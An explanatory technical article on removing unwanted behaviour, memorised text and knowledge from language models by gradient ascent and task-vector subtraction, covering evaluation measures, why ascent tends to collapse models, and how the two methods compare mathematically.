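# Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction for removing unwanted behaviour from language models

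## What does it mean to remove a behaviour from a language model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses something it learned, without training a new model from scratch. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this might be a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or a tendency to give harmful answers. The alternative is to delete the offending material from the training data and retrain, which is far too expensive to repeat for every complaint. Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction are two of the simplest unlearning methods. Both start from examples of the unwanted output and amount to reversing ordinary training, though in different ways.

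### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion of them (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). Given some text, the function computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Removing a behaviour is hard because everything the model can do is spread and entangled across the weights, so there is no separate file of insults or chemistry that a developer could delete.

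Training sets the weights. The developer takes existing text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. In an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the text begins "The quick brown fox", and training should push the probability of "jumps" above that of every other token in the vocabulary. The usual score for the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

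loss = −Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

The sum runs over the tokens of the example. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Low loss on a text therefore means that the model assigns it a high probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If perplexity on ordinary text becomes enormous, the model no longer models language.

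The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) describes a gradient step as subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, which lowers the loss slightly. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an existing model, using a much smaller dataset.

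### Forget sets, retain sets and the two methods

The forget set contains examples of the behaviour to be removed. To remove harmful answers, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used prompts that invite a harmful answer, each paired with such an answer. These pairs cost little to collect because users report them and testers who try to provoke the model produce more, whereas good answers often need a paid human writer. The retain set contains examples of what the model must still do well, such as ordinary factual questions with their answers. Some methods train on the retain set, while others use it only to check the model.

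The make-up of the retain set affects what the model forgets. Yao and colleagues found that when the forget and retain sets differ a lot in format, the model can respond to the format alone. If every forget example is a question with an answer and every retain example is a passage from a book, the model may start failing at questions while still retaining the unwanted concept.

Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the usual gradient step. The developer runs the forget set through the model and updates the weights to increase the loss, which makes the unwanted outputs less likely. In its basic form, the method uses only the forget set.

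In task-vector subtraction, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the unwanted outputs. The resulting changes to the weights form the task vector, and the developer subtracts a scaled version of it from the original model's weights.

### Behaviours, knowledge and memorised text

The criterion for successful removal depends on what is being removed. Memorised text is the narrowest target. For example, a model that can recite a page of a novel should stop reciting it. A body of knowledge is a broader target, because a model can state a fact about a person in any wording. A behaviour, such as replying with insults or explaining how to hurt someone, is a way of responding that appears across many topics and has no fixed content.

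Removing text or knowledge has a clear ideal, at least in theory. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which requires the unlearned model to be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained on the training data without the forget set. Agreement between the two models on a finite list of prompts does not meet that standard.

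Some benchmarks include a retrained model for comparison. TOFU, one of the most widely used, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. No existing model has seen these authors, so researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on all of them and a second copy on all but 1%, 5% or 10%. The second copy shows how the model behaves without training on the omitted authors, who make up the forget set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes TOFU's "forget quality" score as the p-value of a statistical test comparing the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference between them.

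Retraining without the unwanted documents is already a less reliable ideal for removing knowledge than for removing text. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes the aim of a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain documents from the aim of a model that lacks anything one could learn or derive from them. Retraining without the documents achieves the first aim, but not the second if other documents in the corpus teach the same facts. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or a capability may come from records that nobody has identified.

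A retrained reference model is of little use for defining the removal of a behaviour. Yao and colleagues do not compare their result with one, because retraining is too expensive and the training corpus is often inaccessible. Their forget examples need not come from the training data, since they stand for a general concept, harmfulness. Even with an unlimited budget, nobody could list every text that contributed to a model's ability to insult people. A model trained on a scrubbed corpus might also still assemble harmful answers from harmless facts, a risk that *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises for dangerous knowledge. Removal therefore has to be judged by the model's outputs. Replies to harmful prompts should not be harmful, and replies to everything else should stay close to those of the original model.

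Barez and colleagues are pessimistic about targets of this kind. They regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data. They think that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, and that targeted removal alone cannot reliably change them. This seems plausible for values in general. It is easier to tell whether a narrower behaviour has gone, provided the tests are good.

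### Completeness and cleanness

A developer who has run an unlearning method needs to check its completeness and cleanness. Completeness is how little of the unwanted behaviour remains, including on prompts outside the forget set and after later changes to the model. Cleanness is how little the model's other abilities change. Researchers have not agreed on names for these. In *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) divide most of completeness into "accuracy" (on the forget set itself) and "generalizability" (on similar examples outside it), and call cleanness "locality". Xu and colleagues instead use "completeness" to mean whether the tests covered every component of a system in which the information could survive.

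Researchers usually measure how completely a model has unlearned harmful answers by its harmful-response rate. Yao and colleagues sampled 200 harmful prompts used in unlearning and 200 held back from it, then counted the replies that a moderation model flagged. Before unlearning, OPT-1.3B, a small open model, gave harmful replies to 47% of the first group and 53% of the second. The held-back prompts matter more because a model that had only stopped producing the exact forget-set answers would do well on the first group and badly on the second. But these prompts came from the test portion of the same dataset, so a low rate on them is weak evidence about how the model would respond to requests that are in another language or deliberately disguised.

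Studies of toxic language similarly use a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores text for insults, threats and similar content. Errors in the classifier affect all such rates. The moderation model in the experiment above was trained on the same dataset that supplied the harmful prompts. Yao and colleagues take this as a reason to trust its output, and it probably is, but it also means the classifier may be most accurate on the kinds of harm in the forget set.

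A high loss on the forget set doesn't show that a behaviour is gone, so the classifier is still needed. Yao and colleagues found that after about 200 batches of gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, the loss on the unlearned examples had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. These stopped only after about 1,000 batches. The loss measures how unlikely particular answers have become, and a model can give many other harmful answers.

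Test results also depend on how the tester samples the model's answers. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematisation of unlearning research, warn against tests that always take the model's most likely continuation. The unwanted answer can keep a high probability without being the most likely one, in which case a user who asks repeatedly will eventually get it.

To measure cleanness, researchers mostly use perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on benchmarks, often MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects. Liu and colleagues define locality more strictly, as the share of retain examples on which the unlearned model gives the same output as the original, right or wrong. Both approaches can miss damage to anything the tester didn't include. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ko and colleagues in which standard benchmark scores stayed high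 although the model had lost much other knowledge, some of it in fields far from the forget set. Small losses can also add up. Ren and colleagues calculate that a 3% drop per unlearning request could reduce a model's utility by up to 45% after twenty requests.

Neither completeness nor cleanness means much alone. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 50 out of 100 dangerous questions and answers 60 out of 100 exam questions correctly. One attempt at unlearning reduces the harmful replies to 5 and leaves the exam score at 58. A second attempt produces a model that prints "xqxqxq" whatever the prompt. The classifier labels none of this output harmful, so the second model scores perfectly on completeness, but it gets every exam question wrong. An untouched copy of the original chatbot has perfect cleanness and no completeness.

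When Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, harmful replies fell from 47% to 1% on the unlearned prompts and from 53% to 3% on held-back prompts. The replies were mostly whitespace or nonsense, as the researchers had expected. They argue that a model trained only on bad answers can at best reply to a dangerous question with nonsense, and that this does less damage than a harmful answer. That defence is fair as long as the model gives nonsense only to dangerous questions. If it also gives nonsense to ordinary questions, the removal is not clean, but the harm rate is the same in both cases.

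Automatic measures of text quality are limited, so someone also has to read the replies. Yao and colleagues scored fluency by the perplexity of each reply under the original model, but had to discard the score wherever more than 80% of the generated text was one repeated character. They also measured diversity, the share of distinct tokens in a reply. On OPT-1.3B, diversity fell from 0.787 to 0.118 on the unlearned prompts, as expected for replies made up of whitespace. On the larger Llama 2 7B, it rose from 0.355 to 0.953, which is unlikely to mean that the writing improved.

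### Losing an ability or hiding it

A model that has stopped giving harmful answers may have lost the ability to produce them, or it may still have the ability but be prevented from using it. Ren and colleagues classify methods by which of these outcomes they are meant to produce. Removal-intended methods change the weights to erase material learned in training. Suppression-intended methods keep the material out of the answers, though the model may still hold it. They might train the model to reply "I don't know", attach a detector for forbidden questions, or block certain words at the output. Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction are both removal-intended.

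That placement describes an aim, and Ren and colleagues doubt that gradient ascent achieves it. They note that no theory guarantees that the method removes anything, and that several experiments suggest it suppresses information instead. One experiment compared a model's internal representations of TOFU questions about forgotten authors, retained authors and authors the model had never seen. If unlearning had erased the forgotten authors, the representations of questions about them should have resembled those for the never-seen authors. Instead, the retained and never-seen questions still lay close together, while the forgotten ones formed a separate cluster far away. The survey also covers work by Thaker and colleagues, who put a forgotten question next to an ordinary one in the same prompt and found that the model then failed the ordinary one too. The survey's interpretation is that the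 forgotten material has become a trigger that causes wrong answers when it appears in the prompt.

These experiments deal with forgotten facts, and the explanation Ren and colleagues draw from them is about gradient ascent and its variants. The experiments make it more likely that a harmful behaviour also remains in the model after it disappears from the outputs, but they don't show that it does. They also don't settle whether the same is true of task-vector subtraction.

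How much the difference between suppression and removal matters depends on who controls the model. Ren and colleagues think suppression may well be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, so long as the behaviour does not return under expected use, though a data-protection law may require actual removal. Suppression offers less protection when a developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, because a little further training can bring a suppressed ability back. Both suppression and removal can produce a harm rate of zero on the day of unlearning, so completeness also has to cover later changes to the model.

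## How does gradient ascent work, and why does it damage the model?

Where ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, gradient ascent adds it:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, L is the cross-entropy loss on examples from the forget set, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. A run goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the forget set.
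2. Compute the loss on them. If the examples are prompts with answers, count only the answer tokens, which Yao and colleagues found much more effective than counting the prompt as well.
3. Compute the gradient and move the weights a short way along it, so that the loss rises.
4. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.

The stopping rule matters because the loss never levels off by itself. Yao and colleagues waited until the loss on the forget set had risen sharply, then continued for three to five times as many batches. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a more cautious rule in *MUSE*, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books. They stopped after the first epoch (a full pass through the forget set) that left the model worse on retained material than a retrained model, or after ten epochs at most. Plain ascent on the news articles still reduced the model's score on questions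 about retained articles from 55 to zero. They checked the model only once per epoch, so the whole collapse must have happened within a single pass.

Stopping at a chosen value of the forget loss isn't reliable either. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then used several methods to make it unlearn one digit. They tuned each method until the network's forget loss matched that of a retrained network. The networks still differed widely in their outputs, including how often they recognised the forgotten digit.

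### The case for using only bad examples

Yao and colleagues chose gradient ascent because it needs no examples of good answers. If a user asks a model without safety training how to hurt people efficiently, the likely next tokens are words such as "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chatbot towards answers that people prefer, lowers these probabilities indirectly, over many iterations with both good and bad answers. A developer with only bad answers doesn't know how to change the model so that it gives good ones, but can still use ascent to lower the probabilities of the harmful tokens directly. This takes about as much computation as light fine-tuning.

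"Large Language Model Unlearning" answers the common complaint that ascent is a coarse method by arguing that a large language model has enough capacity to tolerate updates that would wreck a small classifier. The paper's own trial of plain ascent counts against this, since OPT-1.3B also began to answer ordinary questions with nonsense after about 1,000 batches. The run that cut the model's harmful replies from 47% to 1% added a penalty to ascent for changing the output on ordinary prompts.

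Gradient ascent directly makes the chosen tokens less likely if the step is small enough, but problems start with how their probability is redistributed to other tokens.

### What one step does to the token scores

Before it outputs probabilities, a language model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

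pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If u is the unwanted token, the loss is −log p_u, which equals −z_u + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating with respect to each score gives pᵢ − eᵢ, where e is a vector with a 1 for the unwanted token and 0 everywhere else. An ascent step taken directly on the scores is therefore

z ← z + η(p − e)

The unwanted token's score falls by η(1 − p_u). Every other token's score rises by η times the probability that the token already had.

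Suppose the only tokens are "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire", with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and "Gun" is the unwanted one. With η = 1, which is far larger than a real learning rate but makes the effect visible, the scores change by −0.30, +0.20 and +0.10. Repeating the step with the new probabilities gives the last column.

| Token | Before | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
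| Gun (unwanted) | 0.70 | 0.594 | 0.017 |
| Poison | 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.886 |
| Fire | 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.097 |

Three quarters of the probability that "Gun" loses in the first step goes to "Poison". After five steps, "Poison" has nearly all the probability, and "Fire" is slightly less likely than at the start. The formula doesn't favour good answers. A refusal becomes more likely only if it already had a high probability, and in a model that needed unlearning it probably didn't.

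A real forget set would also contain answers that begin with "Poison" and "Fire", and ascent would lower the probability of those words too. The probability then moves to whatever likely token ascent does not penalise. This may be why Yao and colleagues got replies made of whitespace.

Gradient ascent also lowers the unwanted token's score faster as the token becomes less likely. Each step lowers the score by η(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the decrease grows towards a constant η as p approaches 0. In the example, the score falls by 0.30 in the first step and by 0.92 in the fifth. Ordinary training raises a correct token's score by the same formula, but p rises towards 1, so the updates shrink as the model learns.

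Penalising a token that was already unlikely does more collateral damage. If the unwanted token is "Fire", at 0.10, and the three starting probabilities are the same, one step moves "Gun" from 0.70 to 0.83, "Poison" from 0.20 to 0.14 and "Fire" from 0.10 to 0.02. "Poison" loses probability, although no example penalised it, because the score of "Gun" rose much more than its own. Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (this is not the Ren of the *SoK* survey). Ascent pushes probability into the output that was already most likely, and does so more strongly when the unwanted output is rare.

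The squeezing effect also occurs in other kinds of training that make some outputs less likely. *SPS* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Squeezing can make even the preferred answer less likely, although the training is meant to do the opposite, so adding a good answer to the training data doesn't necessarily fix the problem. The paper traces this to the gap between the model's prediction and the target, the p − e above, which grows quickly under a reversed gradient in directions where the loss curves steeply.

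### A loss with no upper limit

Ordinary training lowers a loss that cannot go below zero, whereas gradient ascent raises that loss, −log p, which grows without bound as the token's probability p approaches zero. A probability of 0.0001 gives a loss of 9.2, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3. A token with a probability of one in a million is effectively gone for a user, but the objective still rewards making it a thousand times rarer.

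In the three-token example, once one of the other tokens has nearly all the probability, each step raises that token's score by about η and lowers the unwanted token's score by about η. The loss then grows by about 2η per step, indefinitely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar calculation for a simple classifier. The gradient stays about the same size after the model has unlearned the example, so the model's distance from its starting point can grow linearly with the number of steps.

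The outcome therefore depends largely on the number of steps and the learning rate, whose product roughly determines how far the scores move. A few small steps make the unwanted token somewhat less likely and leave the rest of the distribution nearly unchanged. Hundreds of steps push the scores to extremes that ordinary training would never produce.

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, by unlearning 5% of them over ten epochs. Forget quality, which measures similarity to a model retrained without those authors, improved very briefly and then dropped. Utility fell quickly to zero, and the model ended up writing gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. The brief improvement is consistent with ascent moving the model first towards the retrained one and then past it, since a retrained model still gives the forgotten answers a small probability,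 as it would any plausible sentence it had never seen. They think that some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning and that the problem is its speed, so they designed a loss whose gradient shrinks as the model forgets.

### How the damage reaches unrelated text

So far we have looked at a single context and treated its scores as if each step changed them directly. A real model computes its scores from weights that every context shares, and a gradient ascent step changes those weights.

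The last layer of the model shows how this works. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, and the score of token i is the product wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is that token's own list of weights. An ascent step on a forget example changes these weights by η(pᵢ − eᵢ)h. In some other text, where the model computes h′ instead of h, the score of token i therefore changes by

η(pᵢ − eᵢ)(h·h′)

The size of the side effect depends on h·h′, the overlap between the two contexts. Making "Gun" less likely after a violent question also makes it less likely after a question about military history, if the model represents the two questions similarly. The earlier layers also use the same weights for both contexts, so the same side effect occurs throughout the network.

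Many of the tokens that gradient ascent makes less likely aren't specific to the unwanted behaviour. The loss includes every token of a harmful answer, and most of those are words like "the" and "you", commas and verb endings. Ascent penalises these along with the insult or the dangerous recipe, so it is not surprising that the model's grammar gets worse too.

Ren gives a general version of the calculation, in which a small ascent step on one example changes the log-probabilities for another by approximately η·A·K·(p − e). K measures how similarly the two examples' scores depend on the weights, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. In Ren's example with handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for similar-looking images, such as 9s. Reversing the sign of the update reverses this influence but doesn't make it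 more selective.

Zhao and colleagues work out a related quantity, retain cross-leverage, which measures how strongly changes aimed at the forget set carry over into outputs on the retain set. In linear regression it is

K_rf = X_r H_r⁻¹ X_fᵀ

where X_r and X_f hold the retain and forget inputs, and H_r describes how firmly the retain data fixes the weights in each direction. A change in a direction that the retain data fixes firmly counts for less. This matrix governs the side effects when the developer trains on the retain set at the same time. For plain ascent, H_r drops out of the formula and only the raw overlap between inputs is left, because the method never consults the retain set. These formulas are exact only for linear models, and Zhao and colleagues extend them to neural networks by approximation. Still, the matrix is useful because a developer can estimate it before unlearning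 anything. Barez and colleagues regard side effects as hard to predict, given how entangled a model's knowledge is, so even a rough advance warning would help.

### Early success on memorised text

Despite these problems, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) reported good results with plain ascent in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, and their work made the method popular for language models. They used GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, and 200-token passages that the models were known to have memorised. In the main experiment they unlearned 32 passages at once, with a learning rate of 0.00005, and averaged the results over five random selections of passages.

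Jang and colleagues counted the passages as forgotten, and stopped training, once two measures had both fallen below the model's average on 10,000 texts it had never seen. They measured the first, extraction likelihood, by giving the model the beginning of a passage and checking how many ten-token runs in its continuation also occurred in the true continuation. The second, memorisation accuracy, is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right.

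| GPT-Neo size | Epochs needed | Extraction likelihood (%) | Accuracy on nine benchmarks (%) | Dialogue score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 17.2 | 30.9 → 1.0 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3B | 13.8 | 67.6 → 1.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7B | 10.8 | 70.4 → 1.6 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model was almost undamaged, which gives some support to the idea that capacity helps. But the benchmarks, which are classification tasks, can miss damage to a model's ability to generate text. The 1.3B model lost only 0.1 points on them, but about a quarter of its score on dialogue, which requires generating text.

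I would not read too much into the cases where unlearning seemed to improve a model.

Some runs even improved the models, by up to 10.1 points on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This is evidence that the removal was not clean, because it is a large change in an ability that nobody meant to alter.

Jang and colleagues' runs were short. Each batch contained all 32 passages, so an epoch was a single update, and the 2.7B model needed only about eleven updates. Yao and colleagues used around 1,000 batches. Memorised text also starts with probabilities close to 1, where the push is weakest. When Jang and colleagues stopped, the 2.7B model's top prediction was still correct for 31% of the tokens, about the same as on unseen text. The run therefore ended before most of the unwanted tokens had become improbable enough for the push to reach full strength.

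Larger forget sets caused more damage. Unlearning 128 passages at once substantially damaged models of every size, whereas unlearning the same passages in four successive chunks of 32 did almost no damage. Jang and colleagues also found that the later chunks took much less time to forget than the first, and suggest that unlearning generalises. A less favourable interpretation is that unlearning the first chunk had already weakened the model's memory of passages not yet targeted.

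Later work casts doubt on whether a developer can keep removing text in small chunks. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods work at first but degrade the model significantly over subsequent iterations. Lee and colleagues found that utility fell with each of four successive requests. Scale probably explains much of the disagreement with Jang's results. Jang's 128 passages total about 26,000 tokens, while each request in *MUSE* covered 800,000.

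The damage also depends on what the forget set contains. When Jang and colleagues had the 1.3B model unlearn eight passages over ten epochs, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 0.4 points for emails from the Enron corpus and by 4.5 points for patent backgrounds. Unlearning text with a rigid structure, such as code or lists of emails, generally did less harm than unlearning ordinary prose. They leave the reason open, but the pattern fits the overlap argument, since ordinary prose has more in common with everything else the model writes.

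A behaviour such as answering harmful questions is much harder to remove in all these respects. It has no fixed text, so there is no average on unseen passages to use as a stopping point. The forget set also has to cover many different answers, mostly written in ordinary prose. Lee and colleagues describe the results of gradient ascent as mixed, because it succeeded on emails but badly harmed the model in an experiment on toxic comments.

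## How does subtracting a task vector work, and how does it differ from ascent?

Task-vector subtraction uses only ordinary training. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). It has four steps:

1. Copy the model, whose weights are θ, and fine-tune the copy on the forget set with the usual loss. Call the resulting weights θ_ft.
2. Compute the task vector, τ = θ_ft − θ.
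3. Subtract a multiple of it from the original weights: θ_new = θ − λτ.
4. Try several values of the scaling coefficient λ on held-out data and keep one of them.

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. With λ = 0.5, subtraction lowers that weight in the original model from 0.50 to 0.485. The two models must have the same architecture because the method pairs their weights one by one.

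To make GPT-2 less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it for five epochs on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. They then tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and reported the largest value that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 points of the original model's. Trying another value requires no more training, only arithmetic on the weights and another round of tests.

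This rule for choosing λ limits in advance how much perplexity can worsen, so a small change in perplexity partly results from the rule. Damage that perplexity doesn't detect can still be large. The rule also sets no limit on the remaining toxicity, so it gives the most removal possible within the perplexity limit, which may not be enough.

With λ = −1 the formula gives the fine-tuned copy, and with λ = 1 it gives a model equally far from the original in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues call this extrapolation. Earlier work had found that performance on a task usually improves steadily along the straight line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Subtraction relies on performance getting worse as you continue backwards along that line past the original, where no training has taken place. A random vector of the same size had little effect in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments,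 so the direction matters.

### Subtracting an adapter

Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

W_ft = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains almost 17 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The product BA normally starts at zero, so after training it is the task vector for W, and the developer doesn't need to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.

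Subtraction gives W − λBA. Software that loads an adapter normally adds BA to W, so the developer has to negate either B or A to reverse the sign. Negating both leaves the product unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA, and loading that adapter would install the unwanted behaviour. The developer must also apply λ to only one matrix, since multiplying both by λ would scale the product by λ².

An adapter this small can represent only a limited kind of change, but that may be enough. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that the task vector for each layer is close to low-rank. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that in a simplified one-layer model even a rank-one vector, the smallest possible, works almost as well as the full one. Each task in that model depends on a single pattern in the input, and they expect the necessary rank to grow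 with the number of patterns. A broad behaviour such as answering harmful questions would therefore probably need a larger adapter than a narrow one.

### After one step, the two methods give the same model

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the copy for a single gradient step on the whole forget set, with learning rate η:

θ_ft = θ − η∇L(θ)

The task vector is then −η∇L(θ), and subtracting λ times this vector gives

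θ_new = θ + λη∇L(θ)

This is the gradient ascent update with learning rate λη. A single step of either method therefore moves the same amount of probability to the same other tokens and has the same side effects on unrelated text.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence for adding task vectors in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, and the same algebra applies to subtracting them. They describe it as holding for one epoch of training, by which they mean a single update on the full dataset rather than the usual many updates on small batches. They also note that the result isn't exact for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update for each weight. Ilharco and colleagues used a version of Adam.

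From the second step onwards, the methods compute their gradients at different points. Fine-tuning has already made the unwanted output more likely, while ascent has made it less likely. For small η, the weights after two ascent steps at rate λη differ from the weights after subtracting a two-step task vector by approximately

λ(λ + 1)η²H∇L(θ)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. If the gradient were the same everywhere, H would be zero and the methods would give the same result. Raising λ from 1 to 2 triples the gap between the methods. For addition, Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap between combined task vectors and joint training also depends on η² and the curvature, whatever the number of steps.

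In their experiments on image classification, the first epoch contributed most to the total gradient. The gradients of the first five epochs pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the first epoch's gradient (1 would mean the same direction). Ilharco and colleagues similarly found that task vectors approach their final direction early in fine-tuning. If the same holds for language models, subtraction is roughly one long ascent step in a direction computed close to the original model. Gradient ascent recomputes the direction after every step, even once the model has started to break down.

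### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight θ illustrates how much the two methods can differ. Let p = σ(θ) be the probability of the unwanted answer, where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) turns any number into a probability. The loss is −log p, and its gradient is −(1 − p). Each ascent step therefore lowers θ by η(1 − p), and each fine-tuning step raises θ by η(1 − p), where p is the probability at that step.

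With θ = 1 and η = 1, the unwanted answer starts with a probability of 0.73. The last column gives the weight after subtracting the task vector built up so far, with λ = 1.

| Steps | Ascent: weight | Size of last step | Fine-tuning: weight | Size of last step | Subtraction: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.49 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
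| 3 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.49 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 5 | −1.11 | 0.62 | 1.97 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The two methods give the same result after one step. After two steps, their results differ by about 0.11, as the curvature formula predicts. After five steps, ascent has reduced the probability of the unwanted answer to 0.25, and its steps keep growing. The fine-tuning steps have been shrinking, so the task vector has a length of only 0.97, and subtracting it leaves the probability of the unwanted answer at 0.51.

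Here the developer can match ascent by setting λ to about 2.2, which also takes the weight to −1.11. This no longer works when there are more weights. Suppose a second unwanted answer has its own weight, which starts at 4, so the model gives this answer with a probability of 0.98. Five steps of fine-tuning raise this weight by 0.087 and five steps of ascent lower it by 0.093, so matching ascent on it takes a λ of about 1.07. No single λ works for both weights, because the two methods move them in different directions and λ changes only the length of the move.

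More steps widen the gap between ascent and subtraction. After 100 steps from a starting weight of 1, ascent lowers the weight to about −96. Fine-tuning raises it only to about 4.6, so subtraction at λ = 1 gives −2.6, where the unwanted answer has a probability of about 0.07. Accidentally training for too long therefore does much less harm with subtraction than with ascent.

The weight that starts at 4 shows one way subtraction can do less damage than ascent. Suppose it represents an ordinary word in the forget set, such as "the" in the middle of an insult, which has a probability of 0.98 in its context. Fine-tuning barely changes the weight because the word is already so likely, so the word contributes little to the task vector. After 100 steps of fine-tuning and a subtraction at λ = 1, its probability is still 0.95. Ascent also barely changes the weight at first, but after 100 steps the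 weight is about −39 and the word's probability is close to zero. A real model shares its weights between many contexts, so the numbers would be different, but the same formula makes the steps grow during ascent and shrink during fine-tuning.

Unfortunately, this also protects unwanted answers that the model already gives nearly every time. Subtraction changes an insult with a probability of 0.98 as little as it changes the word "the". Ilharco and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where subtraction removed less of a task if fine-tuning had improved the model less on it. They suspect that a small improvement gives a less clear direction to reverse, and they list this as a limitation for behaviours that a model already shows strongly. In the one-weight model, a larger λ would solve the problem, but in a real model it would also magnify everything else in the task vector.

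For such cases they suggest training a copy with gradient ascent and then moving the original only part of the way towards it. In their image experiments, this gave a better trade-off between forgetting and damage than subtraction did. So the distance can be chosen after training with ascent as well as with subtraction. Some of ascent's bad reputation may come from comparing the end of an ascent run with a carefully scaled task vector.

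### What the convergence theorems prove

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this contrast for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and applies σ to the total. The one-weight model is logistic regression with a single feature.

Their theorem about subtraction concerns the fine-tuning stage. Let S be the greatest curvature of the loss. If the learning rate is below 2/S, each step lowers the loss by at least

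η(1 − ηS/2)‖∇L‖²

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the steps cannot keep lowering it by a fixed amount, and it converges to its minimum.

For ascent they prove that the gradient never becomes small:

‖∇L(θ_t)‖ ≥ √C at every step t

C is a positive constant that depends only on the forget set and the starting weights. Each ascent step therefore raises the loss by at least ηC, so the loss grows without limit as ascent continues. Wuerkaixi and colleagues conclude that subtraction is "less prone to over-unlearning" and may damage a language model less.

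The proof for ascent assumes that the forget examples are nearly orthogonal, so that an update on one barely affects the model's output on the others. This condition is missing from the theorem's statement, and it suits unlearning poorly because, according to the same paper, the data in real requests is often highly homogeneous.

The assumption isn't needed for logistic regression. The loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so the gradient never gets shorter as gradient ascent follows it uphill. If g is the gradient before a step and g′ the gradient after it, convexity implies that g′·g ≥ ‖g‖², so g′ is at least as long as g. The result therefore holds for any forget set, however similar its examples are, provided that the gradient isn't zero at the start.

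Convexity is the more serious restriction, because a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that ascent on a language model must diverge. The calculation for token scores in the previous section makes divergence likely, and the collapses that Zhang and colleagues saw on TOFU are consistent with divergence.

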